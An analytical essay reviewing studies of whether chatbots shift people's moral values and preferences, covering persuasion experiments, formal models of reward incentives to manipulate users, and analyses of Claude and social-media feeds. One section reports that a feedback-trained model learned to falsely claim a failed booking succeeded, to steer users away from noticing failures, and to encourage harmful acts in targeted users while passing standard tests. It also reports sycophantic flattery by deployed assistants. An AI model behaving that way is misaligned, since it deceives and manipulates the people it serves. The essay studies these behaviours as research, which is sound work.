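Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report a shift in moral judgments that was still present two weeks later. They recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong, who each read eight one-sentence descriptions of misconduct, such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep, or a manager promoting a relative despite her poor work. Participants rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved.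 After each rating they had a five-minute conversation with a chatbot, speaking aloud while it replied in text, and then rated the same act again. After 14 to 16 days, 47 of them rated all eight acts again.

For four of the acts, the chatbot had secret instructions to change the person's rating. If she had rated the act above 5, it tried to lower her rating by citing mitigating circumstances, such as pressure on the wrongdoer or harm that could be undone. If she had rated it below 5, it tried to raise her rating by citing foreseeable harm and the duties of the wrongdoer's role. For the other four acts, a control chatbot made friendly conversation about subjects such as whether cats or dogs are better.

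The table shows the average ratings of the 26 returning participants whom the chatbot had pushed in opposite directions on different acts. The effect sizes are recalculated from the reported averages and tests.

| What the chatbot did | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later | Effect straight after | Effect two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
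| Argued for a more lenient view | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Talked about something else | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 | None | None |

Teng and colleagues give much larger effects, *d* = 0.735 and 1.576 straight after the conversations and 1.038 and 2.269 two weeks later (2.069 in their abstract), and conclude that the influence grew stronger. Those figures don't fit their own significance tests. For repeated ratings by the same people, the standardised effect is normally the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, and it determines the test statistic:

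$$t = d\sqrt{n}$$

The reported effect of 2.269 seems to be a standard deviation. With 26 people, an effect that large would give $t = 11.6$ and a *p*-value below one in a billion, but the reported *p*-value is 0.008. Dividing the average change of 1.48 by 2.269 gives an effect of 0.65 and $t = 3.3$, which fits the reported *p*-value. The other three figures fit the same explanation. So the effects were moderate to fairly large and, at best, held steady. Teng and colleagues found no significant difference between the second and third ratings.

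Even the steady effect is probably somewhat inflated, because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer again, since they are partly due to chance. Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the control ratings at 5. The control ratings didn't drift over the five minutes of conversation, but over the next two weeks the high ones fell significantly, while the ratings the chatbot had already lowered stayed where they were. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between persuaded and unpersuaded judgements also narrowed, since some of the people the chatbot had talked into leniency would have become lenient without it.

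Participants in the study rated eight acts, each described in a single sentence that leaves out a lot. They answered no questions about values, although the title refers to moral values. Whether the teacher was wrong depends on how hard he hit, whether the school allows it and what he had tried before. A person who learns to imagine a desperate teacher with forty pupils may judge him less harshly while caring just as much about children. Her judgement, like Ruth's preference for the car, depends on her beliefs about the case as well as her values.

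The results also suggest that the conversations changed people's judgements of particular acts rather than how much they cared about fairness. The same people became stricter about some acts and more lenient about others, depending on what the chatbot had argued in each case. If they had come to care more about fairness, they should have judged several unfair acts more harshly at once. The effect did not reliably extend to punishment either. Across all the acts, the chatbot's influence on punishment ratings was modest at first and undetectable after two weeks.

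Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, since participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the one that talked about pets and liked both equally. This is weak evidence, because people may notice that a chatbot is trying to influence them and still like it.

### The defence budget

In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether value framing alone can change a policy preference when the facts are accurate. They asked 336 Americans whether the United States should spend less or more on defence, on a scale from 1 to 8. Each participant then exchanged at least six messages with one of three chatbots and answered the question again.

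Support fell by an average of 0.44 points among people who talked to the chatbot that argued for cuts and by 0.25 among those who talked to the neutral one. It rose by 0.18 among those who talked to the one that argued for an increase. The 0.63-point gap between the two persuasive chatbots equals about 9 points on a 100-point scale, close to what Lin and colleagues measured between opposing chatbots in Canada and Poland. Only the chatbot that argued for an increase differed significantly from the neutral one.

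Wise and colleagues gave their chatbots different policy goals, although they describe the chatbots as differing only in moral emphasis. They told one to convince the user to reduce the budget by stressing lower deficits, and another to convince her to raise it by defending essential spending. Both were to appeal to fiscal conservatism. The comparison therefore shows that a model can use fiscal conservatism to argue for either a smaller or a larger budget. It can't show how much of the shift came from that framing, because no chatbot argued for the same policy without it.

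It is also hard to say whether people's existing values made a difference, since Wise and colleagues inferred those values from where people placed themselves between liberal and conservative. For each group, the table gives the share whose rating moved in the intended direction and, in brackets, the share whose rating moved the same way after the neutral chatbot.

| Political group | Raised their rating after the chatbot for an increase | Lowered their rating after the chatbot for cuts |
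|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 48% (26%) | 23% (17%) |
| Moderates | 40% (32%) | 44% (11%) |
| Liberals | 37% (13%) | 35% (13%) |

Conservatives largely resisted the case for cuts. Liberals responded to the case for more spending about as much as conservatives did, relative to the neutral group. Some subgroups had fewer than 20 people, and liberals mostly started near the bottom of the scale, which left them more room to move up than down.

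Wise and colleagues conclude instead that arguments against people's values often backfired, and count 32 of the 62 liberals who talked to the pro-spending chatbot as examples. But those 32 had left their rating unchanged, as most liberals also did after the neutral chatbot. Only 7 of the 62 (11 per cent) lowered their rating, compared with 13 per cent after the neutral chatbot. Among conservatives who heard the case for cuts, 12 of 35 raised their rating, against 9 of 35 in the neutral group, a difference too small to establish a general effect. Some participants argued more fiercely as the conversation went on, and a few swore at the chatbot, but getting irritated with a chatbot doesn't mean their values changed.

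Participants also rated spending on national security, crime prevention, schools, science and the environment, which the chatbots were not trying to influence. These five ratings are the most useful evidence about values, and none differed significantly between the three groups. If talking about military strength had made people care more about security in general, their ratings for national security and crime prevention should have risen too. As with psychedelics and cannabis in Massachusetts, the change stayed close to the subject of the conversation.

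### Why one shift faded and another lasted

The change Rahman and colleagues found disappeared within six minutes, while the one Teng and colleagues found lasted two weeks, so they are probably different kinds of change. Rahman and colleagues measured how much weight people gave to broad aims, using different questions each time so that participants could not repeat an earlier answer from memory. Teng and colleagues asked about the same eight acts again. Someone who remembers rating the teacher at 5, or remembers the point that persuaded them, has a reason to give a similar answer later. Someone for whom a value has merely become salient has no such memory to draw on.

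The models also had different instructions. They had no position to defend in the American study, while the Hong Kong chatbot was told to oppose each person's own rating. The control groups differed too. The American control group read about the same dilemma, so the comparison isolates what conversation adds. The Hong Kong control group had a conversation that didn't involve the misconduct, so any lasting effect may come partly from thinking about the act for five minutes, and not only from the chatbot's persuasion. Finally, the American study sampled adults of all ages, and the Hong Kong participants were students with an average age of 23. Panel surveys have found that lasting change is more common among the young.

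In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules and another that reasoned from consequences. The 124 participants first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed all 20 with one of the chatbots and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them once more alone.

They scored general moral inclinations instead of single verdicts. In ten of the dilemmas a harmful act brings a greater good, and in the other ten it doesn't, so both moral theories reject it. If $r_1$ is the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the harm brings no greater good, and $r_2$ the share she rejects when it does, the standard formulas are

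$$U = r_1 - r_2, \qquad D = \frac{r_2}{1 - U}$$

where $U$ is her inclination to judge by consequences and $D$ her inclination to judge by rules. Someone who rejects nine of the first ten and five of the second has $U = 0.4$ and $D = 0.83$.

Immediately after the discussions, the groups differed in the directions their chatbots favoured, by *d* = 0.90 on the rule score and 0.98 on the consequence score. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that people had internalised the principles. The result is better evidence of a general change than Teng and colleagues offer, because new beliefs about each case would not easily explain a consistent tilt across 20 cases. But the chatbots had discussed these same 20 cases. New cases would have tested whether people had adopted a principle or remembered 20 conclusions.

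| | What people rated | What the AI had to do | Comparison | Last check | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Schwartz's portraits, new questions each time | Help them think, recommend nothing | An AI-written text about the same dilemma | End of the next task | No detectable difference |
| Teng and colleagues | The same eight acts | Push against each person's rating | Chat about neutral subjects | 14 to 16 days | Most of the change, partly drift |
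| Lyu and colleagues | The same 20 dilemmas | Argue from rules or from consequences | The opposite chatbot | Two weeks | 59% and 74% |

A second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, with 274 Americans and a group who talked to no AI, tested whether this shift in values extended to political views. People who had talked to the rule-based chatbot leaned more towards rules, and that leaning was associated with less support for 10 of 11 new policies, from legal euthanasia to compulsory vaccination. Talking to the other chatbot had no such indirect effect on support for any policy. Lyu and colleagues measured policy views in the same session as the conversation, so a temporary change of emphasis could explain the whole result.

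Two weeks is also a short time in which to judge whether a change lasts. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports that a five-minute chat made Americans feel warmer towards supporters of the other party, but only about 21 per cent of the effect was left after one week. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that an AI's effect on people's attitudes had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 when they were contacted again 5 to 10 months after the conversation. The effect did not fade in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a trial with 400 participants. Talking with an AI raised their scores for intellectual humility, roughly a readiness to accept that one may be wrong, by about 0.4 standard deviations, and the gain was the same 14 days later. Intellectual humility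 is a general trait, so this is evidence against the idea that only changes in opinions about particular cases can last, though nobody yet knows whether the gain would have lasted ten months.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) casts doubt on how often these effects occur in ordinary use. Kalla gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the same period shifted another group by 0.36. Much of the effect seems to depend on getting someone to sit down and argue, which every experiment above paid people to do. But Kalla's covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, whereas considerations like ambition and duty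 come up in almost any request for advice.

### What a decisive trial would measure

A test of the fixed-values thesis has to measure preferences and values in the same people. Suppose a chatbot argued over several conversations that security matters more than independence, using Ruth's commute as the example. Researchers would need people's answers to Schwartz's full questionnaire, spread over days so that a single mood doesn't affect them all. They would also need people's rankings of travel options, their estimates of accident risks, and their choices on subjects that never came up, such as insurance or a job with irregular hours. A change in values should also affect choices on these other subjects, so if only the travel rankings and risk estimates changed, the conversations altered beliefs rather than values.

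The comparison groups matter as much as the questions. One group should discuss the same journeys for the same length of time with a model that takes no side. Another should only fill in the questionnaires, since the answers of Rahman and colleagues' control group drifted without any conversation. Some participants should use an ordinary assistant for weeks, with or without a hidden slant, as in Kalla's trial.

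Experiments need to measure behaviour separately from attitudes. In the experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed what people did. How much people said they had learned closely predicted the change in their attitudes (*r* = 0.85) but not the change in their behaviour (*r* = −0.16). Rokeach's method of sending people a charity's letter months later would still work as a measure of behaviour.

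Such a trial would have to be large. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a standardised difference $d$ between two groups at the usual significance level, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people. An immediate effect of 0.4 takes about 100 per group. If a quarter of it is left after a year, the researchers are looking for 0.1, and that takes about 1,570, though adjusting for people's first answers would reduce the number. With 50 people in each group, as Rahman and colleagues had, a remnant of that size would almost certainly go unnoticed.

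The follow-ups should come the next day, to catch a temporary change in salience, and again after a month and a year. If the portraits, the undiscussed choices and the response to the letter all changed, and a year later still differed from the control group's by about as much as the travel rankings did, the weak form of the thesis would be very hard to defend.

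## What AI systems learn from people's choices, and what they do in use

In the persuasion trials, a researcher told the model what to argue for, but ordinary assistants have no such instruction. Their behaviour comes largely from training on people's choices and ratings, so it matters what a model infers from a choice and how a person's approval rewards it.

### A patient who always chose family doctors

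A patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, even when she has to wait longer for an appointment, and by coincidence they all practise family medicine. An AI assistant that has learned from her choices is then asked to recommend a doctor. It will suggest any doctor who explains things well if it has inferred that she wants to make informed decisions about her treatment. If it has instead inferred that she likes family doctors, it may pick one who rushes and steer her away from specialists who would have suited her better.

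*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that deliberately makes a person's values coincide with superficial preferences. A model first sees 5, 20 or 40 choices that an imaginary user has made between two AI tools. In the paper's example, she always picks a tool that avoids harming people and adapts to its user over one that corrects its past mistakes and always works the same way. She may care about avoiding harm, or she may just like software that adapts. The model then predicts whether she will choose a tool that avoids harm but never adapts or one that corrects mistakes and does adapt. The benchmark covers eleven values (six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross and five values from Schwartz's theory) and twenty pairs of superficial features.

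Nine models from 2024 and early 2025, made by OpenAI, Google and Meta, followed the underlying value rather than superficial features in 30 per cent of about 105,000 predictions, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The best, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 40 per cent, and the worst, GPT-4.1 mini, 23 per cent. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones from the same family. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25 per cent, apparently because their reasoning focused on the superficial features. Telling them to follow the underlying value raised the average only to 33 per cent.

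These rates don't mean that the models misread the evidence, because the evidence can't settle the question. Suppose a model starts out 30 per cent confident that the value drives the user's choices. The value and the feature both predict every choice she makes, so after any number of choices its confidence is still

$$P(\text{value} \mid \text{choices}) = \frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 1} = 0.3$$

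The results fit this reasoning, with rates of 31, 30 and 30 per cent after 5, 20 and 40 examples. The benchmark therefore measures models' default predictions about people, and these models mostly predicted that people choose by surface features. That may sometimes be a sensible guess, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that values don't always guide choices. Human participants who knew what a user valued predicted that user's choice correctly 91 per cent of the time, but no one took the test in the form given to the models, so there is no human score to compare with 30 per cent.

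The 33 per cent is harder to defend, since those models knew that they were supposed to follow the value. Models did well when the researchers told them which values the options embodied, so they seem to have trouble working out a value from a series of choices. In the doctor case, it would help a great deal to ask whether the patient would rather see a family doctor in a hurry or a specialist who explains things. Similarly, a log of Ruth's journeys doesn't show why she changed to the train, but she could explain.

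People tell AI assistants about much more than their choices. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) reports a study in which 20 people texted a chatbot for a month, averaging about 159 messages each. A model then used the messages to predict how each person would answer Schwartz's 57 portraits. Its predictions agreed moderately with people's own answers, though it tended to rate self-direction too high and tradition too low. Participants also saw what the system had inferred, read replies it had written in their voice, and heard its explanations. Thirteen of the 20 ended the study convinced that AI can understand human values, a stronger conclusion than the moderate accuracy supports. A persuader gains from knowing people's values, as the prosecutor does from knowing which judges are lenient, and may also gain if people merely believe that it knows their values.

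### The reward for making people easier to please

An assistant that misreads a patient serves her badly by mistake, but a system can also gain by changing what a person wants. The assistant that could sell Ruth only train tickets would score higher if she came to prefer the train.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalized this incentive in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The standard mathematical model of an AI agent, a Markov decision process, consists of states of the world, actions, the probabilities that actions lead from one state to another, and a single reward function. They replaced the single function with a family of functions $R_\theta$, one for each frame of mind $\theta$ the person might be in, and let the agent's actions affect which frame of mind comes next.

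In their main example, a system decides at each step, say each day, whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them, and scores a day without them at 10 and a day with them at −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores a day with them at 100 and a day without them at −100. If the system stops, he goes back to his old self. Suppose the system's reward is the sum of Bob's scores, and that he scores each day as he feels when it begins. Over $n$ days it gets

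$$\text{showing nothing: } 10n \qquad\qquad \text{showing them every day: } -100 + 100(n - 1)$$

Over two days, showing nothing earns a reward of 20 and showing the theories earns 0. Over three, showing the theories earns 100 and showing nothing earns 30, so a system that plans at least three days ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a person who can change in only one direction. A system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if its long-run average reward would be higher afterwards than the best it could get without the change, because enough later days will make up for any initial loss of reward.

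It is hard to say whose opinion should count instead. Over three days, the totals depend on which Bob does the scoring:

| What the system does | Bob scores each day as he then feels | The original Bob scores every day | The converted Bob scores every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows nothing | 30 | 30 | −300 |
| Shows conspiracy theories every day | 100 | −300 | 300 |

Scoring the system by the opinion Bob had at the start gives the result most people would want here. But if he had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his tastes, it would keep showing him the theories and try to win him back if he lost interest. Scoring it by his opinion at the end is worse, because even over a single day the system scores 100 for converting Bob and only 10 for leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary training on human feedback comes close to this second method, because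 people judge an answer after reading it, by which time it may have flattered them or hidden something.

A system that plans only one day ahead would leave the original Bob alone, but a news app with the same limit would choose clickbait, which attracts attention today but loses readers' trust later. The paper compares eight rules for what such a system should maximise. Each one either rewards some influence that people would object to or can forbid the system from doing almost anything. Under the most cautious rule, the system may act only if every version of the person it could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as no action. The original Bob objects, so the system shows him nothing.

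The same rule would stop a fitness app from nudging Diana to exercise. When she is tired, she scores being left on the sofa at 10 and being nudged at −100. Once she is moving, she scores being nudged at 100 and being left alone at −100. These are the same scores as Bob's. Anyone who thinks the app may nudge Diana but the other system may not convert Bob must be relying on something the scores leave out. Theories of legitimate influence are attempts to identify it.

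The arithmetic also works only if the two Bobs use the same scale. The original Bob could protect himself by scoring a day of conspiracy theories at −1,000, but the converted Bob could then raise his own score, and the model has no rule for where this should stop.

Little of this depends on whether basic values can change. The frame of mind $\theta$ covers anything that affects how a person rates an outcome, including her beliefs and mood. Someone who thinks basic values are fixed can therefore accept the whole argument and conclude that such a system would influence people's beliefs.

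Later theory has paid more attention to systems that hold people where they are. In the model of Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, every person has an assistant that keeps a running estimate of her values, and talking to it pulls her values towards that estimate. Meanwhile the world changes, and she learns from experience which values suit it. If we leave out friends and random variation, and suppose that the best-suited values $E$ move at a steady speed $v$, their equations imply that her own values $V$ settle at a distance behind:

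$$E - V = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

Here $w$ is how fast she learns from the world, $\alpha$ is how strongly the assistant pulls, and $\lambda$ is how fast it updates its estimate. If the pull is four times the rate of updating, she ends up five times as far behind as she would be without an assistant. An assistant that updates quickly does much less harm. The model uses no data about people, and its assumption that some set of values best suits each age is debatable. But it shows how an assistant that reflects a person's past values could slow a change she would otherwise have made.

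### Training on simulated users

Carroll also worked on an early experimental test of the incentive, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all the test conversations. Other models simulated its users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers retrained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the process until its ratings stopped improving.

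| Setting | What earned a thumbs-up | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful the user badly wanted to do | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a booking tool that fails | Almost anything except news of the failure | Claim that the booking had worked, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after the user tried it | Leave out the drawbacks |
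| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme opinions |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In two of the four settings, the model only gave users what they already wanted. The booking and advice settings came closer to changing a preference. When the booking tool failed, the model might ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather, because a user who dropped the trip would never learn that the booking had failed. In the advice setting, the model selectively disclosed information, and hesitant users became much more likely to take the harmful step.

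Most real people would object to a therapist who encouraged them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy setting with only 2 per cent of users rewarding such encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them to take drugs, but still gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language no longer showed any difference from the original model.

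Two remedies helped only partly. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the data, although it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better on the whole. But in the booking setting, instead of lying about the booking, the model then gently tried to talk the user out of the trip, which is harder to detect.

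These were small models by today's standards, and the users were simulations whose tastes the researchers had chosen. A later event made part of the findings more credible. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model conspicuously flattering, and withdrew it within days. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check.

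Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has since published evidence from its own users. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The ones that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions got a thumbs-up more often than average. This doesn't prove that people prefer riskier answers, because the ratings cover whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

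The same team tested whether a current reward model, of the kind used in training, passes that preference on. They wrote 360 prompts designed to lead a model to take over the user's judgement, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and let the reward model pick the best. The chosen answers were about as likely to take over the user's judgement when the reward model had more answers to pick from. So a reward model that also favours honesty and harmlessness didn't create the problem Williams and colleagues had found, but it did little to discourage it.

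### What Claude's users asked for

Before asking whether an assistant changes people's values, it helps to know which values it expresses. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues took a random sample of 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 that called for judgement rather than mainly facts, and had a model list the values Claude showed in each. They counted as a value any consideration about what is good or important that guided an answer, which is a much looser definition than Schwartz's. Of the 3,307 values listed, the most common were helpfulness (23.4 per cent of the conversations), professionalism (22.9 per cent) and transparency (17.4 per cent).

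Claude mostly went along with the values its users expressed, and often repeated them. It strongly resisted them in 3.0 per cent of the conversations, typically when someone asked for something that Anthropic's rules forbid. In conversations about wellbeing and relationships, it tended to acknowledge the person's concern and then suggest another way of looking at it. If Claude does influence people's values, one would expect to find it in these conversations, but the study didn't follow anyone beyond a single conversation. It also counted users' values only if they stated them, and 55 per cent of the conversations contained none.

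The second Anthropic study looked for harm directly. Sharma and colleagues, who take their idea of values from Schwartz, give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could lead them to believe that the forest is scrubland, press them to rank economic needs above nature when that isn't their own view, or write a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think. The team used Claude models to rate how much each of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 risked these three kinds of harm.

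| Risk | Conversations with a severe risk | Conversations with signs that the harm occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Distorted actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

The risk was highest in conversations about personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5 per cent of those about health and wellness, carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. At 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of 0.076 per cent would mean 76,000 a day with a severe risk to someone's beliefs.

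When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing too readily with what they already thought, and seldom by inventing facts. Most of these conversations escalated, as in the simulation of the woman who feared vaccines. Some users who came to believe in a conspiracy ended relationships or sent accusing messages, and most of them still believed in it when the conversation ended.

In the conversations about value judgements, by contrast, a user would ask "am I wrong?" or whether a partner's behaviour was manipulation, and Claude would call the partner toxic or narcissistic and say what to do. Users asked for such verdicts in nearly every case and seldom argued with them. A verdict on one partner is more like the judgements of misconduct in the Hong Kong experiment than like a person's value priorities.

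Anthropic made these estimates about its own product, using its own models to classify the conversations. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, so the model could still have confused "moderate" with "severe". The first filter missed roughly a tenth of the conversations that carried a moderate or severe risk. Anthropic published its prompts, so other companies could run the same analysis on their own assistants. Among conversations that users rated, the share with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

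### What conversation records can't show

Suppose a woman describes her partner's behaviour to an assistant, which calls him manipulative. She thanks it and leaves him. The record would look the same whether she had already decided to leave and wanted support, the assistant had pointed out something true that she had missed, or it had talked her out of a relationship that was worth keeping by her own idea of love.

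To tell whether an AI assistant changed what someone wanted, a researcher needs to know what that person would have wanted without asking it. If 60 of every 100 people who ask an assistant about leaving their partners go on to leave, the assistant had a huge effect if only 20 would have left anyway, and almost none if 58 would have. Conversation records show only the 60, not how many would have left anyway. Comparing users with non-users would also mislead, because people who ask about leaving are likely to be closer to leaving already.

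The records show that people asked for verdicts. But someone who asks "am I wrong?" may be hoping for reassurance, and her question isn't a request for help deciding how much loyalty should matter to her. Others do want guidance, as people do from a priest or a doctor, and Sharma and colleagues stress that deferring to someone is not in itself a harm. A thumbs-up doesn't show which of these a person wanted.

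Looking for regret doesn't fill the gap either, because the team counted a harm as having occurred only if something in the same conversation revealed it, such as a user sending a message Claude had written and then complaining that "it wasn't me". Someone whose values had shifted would have no reason to complain. The team found no distorted value judgements that met this test among 1.5 million conversations, which is what one would expect if there were none or if the distortion was complete. Among the conversations that users rated, those the classifier put in this category scored well below average, which suggests that the method finds mainly the cases people noticed.

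### Experiments on social media feeds

An experiment can supply the missing comparison by randomly assigning who is exposed to the influence. The largest such experiments outside the laboratory concern social media, where an algorithm chooses which posts each person sees. This is selective disclosure on a huge scale, though it is usually meant to hold people's attention rather than to promote a view.

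During the 2020 American election campaign, academics and Meta ran several such experiments. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some of 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranking. Over three months, those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Their views on issues, feelings about the two parties and political knowledge did not change detectably. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues ran a three-month experiment among 23,377 users that cut what people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed.

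These results are evidence against the idea that feeds easily change people's opinions. But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected in 2024 that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed was probably more reliable than usual during the experiment. The participants had also already been using the platforms, often for years. If the algorithm had changed their opinions in that time, removing it for three months might not change them back.

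In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Turning the algorithm off had no clear effect on political opinions, much as on Facebook. Turning it on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved their opinions in a conservative direction. They became about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as crime and immigration, and about 7 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Turning the algorithm on or off did not affect which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

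This pattern resembles the AI trials, in which particular opinions changed but broader loyalties mostly didn't. The experiment didn't use a values questionnaire, so it can't show whether anyone came to care more about security or whether the posts only made people think more about crime.

Deliberately changing what a social media feed shows can also change how people feel about the other party. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility to political opponents or to democratic norms. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, they showed some of 1,256 users more of these posts and others fewer. Warmth towards the other party fell by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale among users who saw more of the posts, and rose by about the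 same amount among those who saw fewer.

Gauthier and colleagues also found a likely reason why turning off X's algorithm did so little. The algorithm promoted posts by conservative activists, and people who saw them began to follow those accounts. They still followed the accounts after the algorithm was turned off, so they kept seeing the posts. Someone who looked only at these users' records would conclude that they read conservative activists by choice, and would have no reason to suspect that the feed had influenced them.

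## When is it legitimate to reshape what someone wants?

Proof that X's algorithm had changed what some users want would not show that anyone had wronged them. Teachers, friends and novels also change what people want, and few people object. Writers on AI alignment call the difficulty of telling acceptable changes from unacceptable ones the value change problem. The argument has three premises: people's values can change, only some ways of changing them are legitimate, and AI systems are increasingly able to affect how they change. If these are true, developers can go wrong either by building a system that changes people's values illegitimately or by building one that holds people back from changes they had every right to make.

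### Changing ends or only means

The case for the first premise starts with childhood. A six-year-old has no view on privacy or marriage, but by thirty she usually has strong ones. If a girl who hates fights could become either a pacifist or a police officer, depending on whom she meets, then growing up settles something that her early character left open. Someone who thinks values are fixed can say that the adult's values were already hidden in the child, but that would mean the child could not have turned out otherwise.

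Adults leave questions open as well. Ruth believes in fairness but has never considered whether she owes it to animals, and once she decides, that value will have a different scope. New technology also raises new questions. Before doctors could freeze embryos, nobody had a view on which spouse should keep them in a divorce.

The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), discusses experiences that change a person in ways she can't foresee, such as having a child. A woman can't work out beforehand how much she would like being a mother, because motherhood may change what she likes. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who set out to acquire a value. Someone who signs up for a course on opera may suspect that opera is worth loving, though she doesn't love it yet. Callard argues that the student is acting rationally on her partial grasp of a value she hopes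 to grasp fully later.

Critics reply that in these cases only the person's means change, and not her terminal values, which are the things she wants for their own sake and would not want to lose. If the opera student has always valued beauty, they argue, opera is just a new way of getting it. Her opinions about how to organise society may also change, but only because she has a deeper, constant view about how such opinions should change. These critics may still admit that real people are confused about their values, that they often can't tell means from ends, and that their values drift.

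The strength of the reply depends on what "terminal" means. If terminal values are by definition the ones that never change, nobody can test the claim, as with Stigler and Becker's fixed tastes, and it doesn't help predict whether the student will end up loving opera, jazz or neither. If the critics instead name particular values in advance, surveys of the same people over several years are evidence against the claim.

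The reply makes most sense as advice that people should work out what they want for its own sake and then protect it. But giving that advice means accepting the first premise, since nobody needs to protect something that can't change. It is also doubtful advice for someone who isn't sure she has finished learning what matters.

### Judging the process

Ben suspects he has missed something about sailing. He takes lessons, is bored and seasick for weeks, and by the end of the summer loves it. Carl also comes to love sailing, but only after joining a sect that worships the sea and keeps its members drugged and short of sleep. Most people would object to what happened to Carl but not to what happened to Ben. Since both men end up loving sailing, the objection must be to how Carl came to love it.

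One proposal is that a change of values is legitimate to the extent that the person directs it herself and can slow, stop or redirect it. Ben could have given up at any point, unlike Carl. Many cases fall in between. If a video app shows someone sailing clips until he buys a boat, nobody has forced him, but he didn't go looking for sailing, and the company earns more the longer he watches. The proposal also has trouble with Paul's main example, becoming a parent, because a parent can't stop halfway, yet hardly anyone thinks that parenthood changes people illegitimately. Perhaps it is enough that a parent chose to become one knowing that she couldn't go back.

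Cases without sects or drugs are harder to judge. Suppose Ruth doesn't know that her travel assistant earns commission on rail tickets. It tells her, truthfully, that a season ticket costs less than petrol and parking, that she could read on the way, and that crashes on her road injured four people last year. It never mentions that one train in five runs late or that the last one home leaves at seven. She gives up driving, and after a year of planning her evenings around the timetable, she cares less about being able to leave when she likes.

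### Would she endorse the change with full information?

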